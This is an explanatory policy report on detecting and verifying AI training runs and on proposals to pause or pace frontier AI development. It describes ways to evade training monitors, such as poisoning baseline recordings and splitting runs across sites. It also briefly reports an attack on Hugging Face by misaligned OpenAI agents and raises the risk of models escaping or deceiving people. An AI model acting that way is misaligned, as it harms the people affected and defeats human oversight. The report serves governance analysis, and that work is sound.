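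Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could tell training from other uses of AI and from ordinary computing with 97% accuracy, even for models new to their detector. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it down by between 28% and 69%. The detector caught three at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, until they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the model's weights are updated.

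A detector built to recognise known disguises may miss a new one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests a monitor that compares one chip's supply current with recordings made during permitted work and flags anything that looks different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

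That rate is impressive for one chip, but 29,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 79,000 false alarms a day. An inspector would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which seems reasonable because a large run uses many chips at once. The more serious weakness is that somebody has to record permitted work on the operator's own hardware. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. It still recognised undisguised training, so testing it with a known example would not have exposed the problem.

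A power meter on a whole data centre would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of training runs within five minutes if the operator did not try to hide them. Of eight ways to disguise a run, only one worked well, and over a full day the meter would still detect at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small experiments, that disguise also required roughly two to three and a half times as much computing power to train an equally good model. But the detection rates come from a simulated data centre, and nobody knows yet how well the method would work on a real one. The method also relies on a rhythm in power use that some other kinds of computing share.

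### Checking what a run actually did

A power meter can show that a company is training a model, but an inspector needs to know whether the run is the one the company declared. Repeating parts of the run could help establish this, and methods for doing so have improved since 2023.

Different types of chip round numbers slightly differently, which used to make it hard to repeat training exactly on another machine. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, describes a small model whose training outsiders can reproduce exactly, step by step, on different kinds of ordinary hardware. Many auditors can each check a few steps, so none of them has to repeat the whole run. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional repeats, and report that this adds little work for the developer. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2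 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times larger than the biggest of those. A frontier company would also have to let an inspector handle some of its most valuable secrets.

Inspectors can also check the other work in a data centre. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that, on many Nvidia systems, a model's answers can be reproduced exactly if the company records details such as the weights and the type of hardware. So if a company says it used 50,000 chips all week to answer customers, an inspector could repeat a sample of the answers, estimate how many chips the work needed, and ask the company to explain any large number left over.

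Other parts of the system exist mainly as designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic into and out of a group of chips, so that inspectors could compare it with what the company declared. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a larger system for two parties who don't trust each other's digital chips at all. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that can verify what software a chip is running, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they are better suited to jobs on a single chip than to a whole frontier run.

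Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think governments could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, network recorders, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. A cheat would then have to defeat all six. They warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic, and thinks that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort has hardly started. In 2026 a fully verifiable data centre was still one of the recommendations in Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI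 R&D?*

A national regulator can demand documents, question employees under oath and punish a company for lying, so it could learn a great deal from a chip register and a few competent inspectors without waiting for elaborate verification technology. That technology matters most when rival governments are checking each other, because a company's own government might be helping it to cheat.

### Training split between many sites

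All of these methods depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. A developer could try to evade detection by dividing a run between many small sites connected over the internet. Each site would train a copy of the model, and the sites would combine their results only occasionally, so they would exchange far less data than chips in a normal data centre do.

Rahman simulated splitting a training run across many sites and concluded that a determined developer could exceed every existing compute threshold using sites too small to be listed on any proposed register of computing clusters. The hardware would cost tens of millions of dollars at the European threshold and nearly $4 billion at the American one. Because splitting the work is inefficient, a model trained this way at the American threshold would be only about as good as one trained in a single data centre with a fifth of the computation.

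This is mostly a future risk. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one two-hundredth of the American threshold, and the simulation extrapolates far beyond the small experiments it relies on. No company has a commercial reason to accept the extra cost today. But a strict limit on training would give companies a reason, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that these methods work better as models get larger.

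Watching internet traffic probably wouldn't help much, because the sites would need no more bandwidth than many households have. Rahman puts more trust in a register of individual chips. The register would still work however the owner arranged the chips, especially if outsiders could verify each chip's location. A trusted computer could send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the computer. Most chips already in use don't support this check, and replacing them would take years.

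People may be the weakest point of a secret operation, because workers have to buy, install and repair the machines at hundreds of sites, and any of them could report it. Rahman notes that the US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, and suggests a similar programme for secret training runs. Inspectors could follow up on reports with visits at short notice, as American and Russian inspectors did at each other's nuclear sites. These methods need no new hardware, but they work less well against a state, which can frighten its employees into silence.

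### Better algorithms

The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, but estimates of how fast vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of a roughly three- to fourfold fall per year, but questions them. One of these, from Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the falling price of running models rather than on training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute later developers need to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold per year. The table shows what each rate would mean for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

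| Yearly fall in the compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 3,200 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | About 110 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | About 8 |

A regulator that lowered its threshold every year could probably keep up with the slowest rate, but at the fastest it would soon have to find training runs on a few machines in an office. The high figures call for some caution because they depend on how one measures ability and on rough estimates of what companies used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help much more at large scale, so developers with few chips may have gained less than the averages suggest.

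### Reinforcement learning and use

Companies now put a lot of computation into reinforcement learning after the main training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes one part of this work, generating the model's attempts at tasks. This looks much like ordinary use of a model and is easier to spread over several sites than the main training. The power studies tested conventional training and fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how well their detectors would work on a large reinforcement learning run. This gap is important because the biggest run that OpenAI put on hold in August 2026 was a reinforcement learning run.

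The largest training run does not always produce the most capable model. GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, although Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to continue the pattern. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which would put one of the leading models of 2025 below the American threshold.

A model can do more if it has longer to work on a problem, or if many copies of it work together. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds leave out the computation used to run a model. A regulator could count that too, and very heavy use would still need a large data centre. But the total alone would be a poor measure of danger, since a popular chatbot may use more computing power than a small group of agents looking for software flaws.

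Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few, so detecting the training of a dangerous model is far easier than finding everyone who is using a stolen copy. Compute monitoring therefore works best before a model exists. It also works better now, while frontier training still needs tens of thousands of chips, than it is likely to in a few years.

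## Pausing or slowing frontier training

Being able to detect large training runs would matter most if companies or governments agreed to stop or slow them. People have proposed several ways to stop or slow training. A pause for a set time, such as six months, ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has learned by then. Another kind of pause starts when a test shows that a model is dangerous and ends when its developer has dealt with the danger. A ban lasts until somebody shows that going further is safe, which could take decades. Pacing lets training continue but slows it, for example by making a company wait before it uses its newest model to build the next one.

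A company can resume training after a fixed pause without proving anything, but lifting a ban requires proof that may never be found. In their threshold policies, companies originally promised a pause triggered by a test, but each made that promise separately and most have since weakened it. The proposals below would bind several companies or all of them.

### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI companies to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include all the key companies and to be verifiable by outsiders. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

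The signatories also wanted companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules. Outside experts would audit compliance, and systems that followed the rules would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, governments would set up regulators, track large amounts of computing power and make companies liable for harm.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. No leading company announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Musk launched a competing AI company, xAI, in July.

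The letter had a practical weakness because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" or had a way to check whether a company was training such a model. It brought the idea of a pause to a wide audience, but it may have made later warnings less credible. Alaga and Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI who published their own plan that September, thought it had probably contributed to a backlash, because sceptics saw a gap between the warnings and what the models of 2023 could do.

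### Yudkowsky's case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. A week later, in the Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for far too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under anything like the conditions of the time.

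Researchers took more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the models of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought that making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. In most sciences, people can learn from failed attempts over such a period, but he thought the first serious failure with a superhuman AI would kill everyone who might have learned from it.

He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and set a limit on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. They would enforce the ban even against countries that had not signed, if necessary by bombing a rogue data centre, and would accept some risk of nuclear war to do so.

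The 30-year estimate rests only on an analogy, and many researchers think the danger is much smaller than Yudkowsky does. But he is right that the length of a fixed six-month pause has no connection to how long the work will take. If he is also right that nobody gets a second try, a pause should not end just because a deadline has passed.

### Coordinated pausing

A test could decide instead when a pause begins and ends. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe a scheme with five steps. Suppose that a company is halfway through training a model:

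1. Evaluators test the model and find that it can help a novice make a dangerous virus.

2. The company stops training the model and any similar ones, does not release them, and restricts access to similar models already on sale. It also stops publishing related research, so that others can't copy the result.

3. Other developers learn of the finding and do the same with their own similar models.

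4. The company isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.

5. Everyone resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test that triggered the pause.

Under this scheme, unlike under the companies' own policies, one company's bad result stops its competitors too. A dangerous ability that appears in one model will probably soon appear in others of similar size and design. The scheme also gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety research, because a rival's failure would halt its own work.

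Alaga and Schuett compare four ways of running the scheme:

| Version | What makes a company pause | Who checks | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, though employees may report violations | Each company |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | A contract between each developer and the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
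| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

"Coordinated Pausing" (2023) rates voluntary pausing lowest, because money and prestige could easily outweigh public pressure. A contract would be firmer, but a company could still break it and pay the penalty. The paper judges that a mutual auditor, which would test the models of several companies that had agreed to pause if any model failed, comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. It also argues that the law should eventually require pausing.

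Companies could also misuse the scheme. A leader might trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and if developers used different auditors, a company that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers. They did not say how dangerous a result has to be, or which models count as similar. They had good reason to leave this open in 2023, when few such tests existed, but companies would disagree about these details.

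The industry is far from such a system. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out a critical cyber threat from Astra, stopped some of its work and told the public, which roughly matches the first two steps. But OpenAI's rivals had no agreement to stop work on similar models, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

### The competition-law problem

Competition law normally forbids companies from agreeing with each other not to build better products for a while. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act has a similar effect in the United States, and Alaga and Schuett warn that US courts may not accept public safety as a defence.

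Alaga and Schuett suggest some ways to avoid conflict with competition law. Each company could make its own promise without discussing it with the others. An auditor or regulator could tell the other companies about a failed test, so that competitors never exchange plans or commercial secrets. Companies should also avoid punishing a rival that refuses to join. Alaga and Schuett are not competition lawyers and advised companies to consult the authorities first. A law that required pausing would solve much of the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. Governments have also exempted other industries from competition law for important public purposes.

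### Would rivals and China carry on?

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leading AI companies paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He thinks that a company needs a lead and some market power to be able to afford expensive precautions. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored his post, though he says that his views are independent.)

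This is a good argument against one company stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a rule that covers every company. The lead is also small. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the most careful company has only a few months to spend on precautions before others overtake it.

A national rule would still not bind other countries. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that people exaggerated the danger of China catching up during an American pause. They expected any pause to be short, American export controls to keep the best chips out of China, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building frontier language models. They were wrong about the last point, since companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba now build very capable ones. In 2025, researchers at MIRI estimated that the nearest Chinese company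 might catch up about six months into an American pause. So the United States could probably pause briefly on its own without losing its lead, but a long pause would need China's agreement.

### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Chip factories would keep running during a pause on training. If the largest training run would normally grow fourfold a year, and companies kept buying chips through a two-year pause, the first run afterwards could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, that run would be equivalent to one 144 times as large (16 × 9) using the old algorithms. Researchers would have had no chance to study intermediate models that might have given some warning.

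Alaga and Schuett take this problem seriously and reply that a pause has to slow research on new capabilities as well as releases. Regulators could also raise the limit in steps after the pause, with tests at each step, or restrict chip production. These measures are reasonable but would make the pause much more intrusive. The problem is smaller for a pause of a few weeks after a failed test, and smaller still for pacing, under which companies would keep training.

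### Would anyone use the time well?

Safety researchers can't do much with extra time if they have nothing useful to study. This was a fair objection to the open letter, because the models of 2023 were too weak to show many of the worrying behaviours. It applies less to a pause triggered by a test, which begins only when there is a dangerous model to examine. Some safety methods, such as RLHF, also make models more useful, so companies might continue to improve their models during a pause and call it safety research. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the computing power and data that companies could use for such research, and how much more capable the research could make their models.

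But the letter's signatories also asked for agreed safety rules and outside auditors, and people could have worked on both without a more capable model. More than three years later, the industry still has no agreed standard for safe training runs and has only begun to give outside evaluators access. A six-month pause in 2023 could have given this work an earlier start, though it probably would not have solved alignment.

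### What would delay cost?

A pause would also delay the good that AI could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The issue is personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

The disagreement over pausing depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk of human extinction and how much it would delay the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year. As a rough calculation, if AI would prevent all of these deaths, a pause that delayed this by a year would result in 60 million more deaths. But if the pause also reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save, in expectation, about 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, before counting future generations. The benefits of AI would almost certainly arrive more slowly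 than this assumes, which strengthens the case for waiting.

Nobody knows whether a year's pause would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, by ten or not at all. It could even increase the risk if it mainly moved frontier training to a more careless company or country. Someone can therefore accept that extinction is possible and still oppose a pause because they think it would do little to prevent it.

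### A treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI turned the case for a long ban into a draft treaty. Their plan has much in common with Yudkowsky's article. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which they say might take decades.

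The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the maximum compute, and training DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

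Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored site. At the speed Meta got from its chips, 16 of them would perform

16 × 4 × 10^14 operations a second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10^20 operations a day.

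Such clusters would reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach the threshold for the ban. An owner could fairly easily cheat on the approval rule with one cluster, but would have to combine many of them over the internet to break the ban in a reasonable time.

The treaty's most controversial part would restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues regret this but think it unavoidable, because better algorithms would otherwise eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so inspectors could interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers. Enforcing the restriction still seems much harder than counting chips, because a researcher needs only a small computer to test many ideas, and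 governments would have to decide which ideas could lead to superintelligence.

If a country openly broke the rules, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then take stronger action to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Governments might also abuse their power to monitor chips and researchers, but Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence controlled by a few company leaders would be a greater threat to freedom. Their main argument is that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than any other industry is allowed to impose on the public.

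They acknowledge that no government had the political will for such a treaty, and propose building up to it from smaller steps, such as sharing information. Waiting is risky, though, because they designed the treaty for a world in which training is the main danger. They warn that once models can do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing models. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that models may already be doing much of that work, so a treaty signed in 2027 might need to be considerably more intrusive than the 2025 draft.

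### Plan A and a ban in Congress

*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, proposes slowing AI development instead of halting it. Its "Plan A" is a detailed story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries continue to improve AI, but slowly and in the open. Each side can destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down.

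The draft treaty from MIRI's researchers would restrict the most dangerous AI research, while Plan A, by Larsen and colleagues, would make all AI research public so that governments could see what companies were doing and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. Openness fits better with how science normally works and would stop one company from gaining a secret lead. But anyone who stayed outside the deal could learn the same methods, so Plan A relies even more on control of the chips. Larsen and colleagues recommend the deal rather than predict it, and they wrote it as a story to expose problems that a list of policies might hide.

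In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the article's title suggests, any definition broad enough to stop superintelligence early may also cover products that people already use. The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

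### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious extent, and he likened using them for alignment research to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

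Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every frontier company should behave as if the attack had happened to it.

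He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic committed to this immediately.

2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.

3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

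The second step runs into competition law, a problem that Alaga and Schuett described in 2023. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the US government to waive competition law so that companies can coordinate, and that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for such a waiver.

Amodei's account of 2023 is only partly convincing. He is right that today's models are much better research subjects. But if companies had put the evaluators, standards and legal exemptions in place earlier, they would now be able to slow down together. Instead, they have to do so while AI is improving faster than before.

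### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance, and would slow frontier development more generally. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great. He also believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this.

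In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm even when they obey that law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. Amodei's position on state law is a clear improvement on Anthropic's October draft bill, which would have overridden such state laws.

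Amodei also said that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay was mainly to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

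Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer almost absurdly small. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thought 85 was closer, and that the only safe choice was to stop the car. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that AI would go through six more generations once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, within the extra year or two that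 Amodei wants.

Even those totals overstate the delay, because staff and older models can continue the research while the newest model waits. The pledge also lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier. It still has some value as an experiment, since it will show whether a company can keep such a rule and what it gives up by doing so. If evaluators inside Anthropic can confirm that it kept the rule, legislators will have a working example to draw on.

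Alaga and Schuett had listed pressure from investors among the obstacles to a pause. But Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, though one day's trading proves little.

### Altman, Musk and the critics

Altman supported Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared and said that OpenAI would match the commitment to admit evaluators. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though he stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the greater focus on safety to have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Musk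 backed Amodei's call too. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, so he has not always slowed down when he supported doing so.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that no company should set the pace or design its own regulation. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. In Karpf's view, every part of the plan benefited Anthropic, and the company could revise any part that got in its way. He wanted the government to use its existing powers, including those of the Federal Trade Commission, more aggressively and to make the industry pay for the harm it causes.

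Other critics think the warnings are a trick to advertise the product or win favourable rules. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry, and that by 2017 he was talking about making AI companies cooperate.

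Alexander's evidence is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but it does not refute Karpf's argument, because a sincere chief executive can still find reasons why a rule should not apply to his own company at the moment. Anthropic's record supports Karpf, since it dropped its earlier promise to stop even if its rivals continued. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic hopes to set an example that others will copy, but has to stay near the front to do so, which also encourages them to go faster.

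### Was Anthropic slowing down?

METR examined Anthropic in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts this speedup with Amodei's call to slow down. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

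METR's assessment ended in October, before Anthropic announced the delay and the waiting period, so it doesn't measure their effect. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks a year and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in about 87. To return to its earlier pace, it would have to stop for about 25 weeks a year. METR's estimate is uncertain, but even at 1.3 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have to stop for 12 weeks. The actual delay applied only to the pre-training of one model, and other work could continue.

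Anthropic's measures probably made it a little slower than it would otherwise have been, but they were far too small to offset the acceleration that had alarmed Amodei. They would help more if other companies adopted them too, because each company could then wait without falling behind.

### What governments have done

Governments have made less progress towards an agreement than the companies' statements might suggest. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this did not limit training. Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, and Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation.

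A hotline could help if a model escaped and one country mistook its actions for an attack by the other, though it would not slow training. It also resembles the first stage of MIRI's plan, in which governments build trust and share information before accepting limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, shortly before they signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests.

An agreement on training would be much harder, partly because American policy aims to keep China behind. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without really demonstrating it. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei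 wants. China would have little reason to accept a limit that kept it in second place. The United States could offer to relax its export controls in return, if it is willing to do so.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

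The G20 includes the United States and China, so it is a sensible place to start. But none of the four subjects is a limit on training, so a country could probably support all of them without delaying a run. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.
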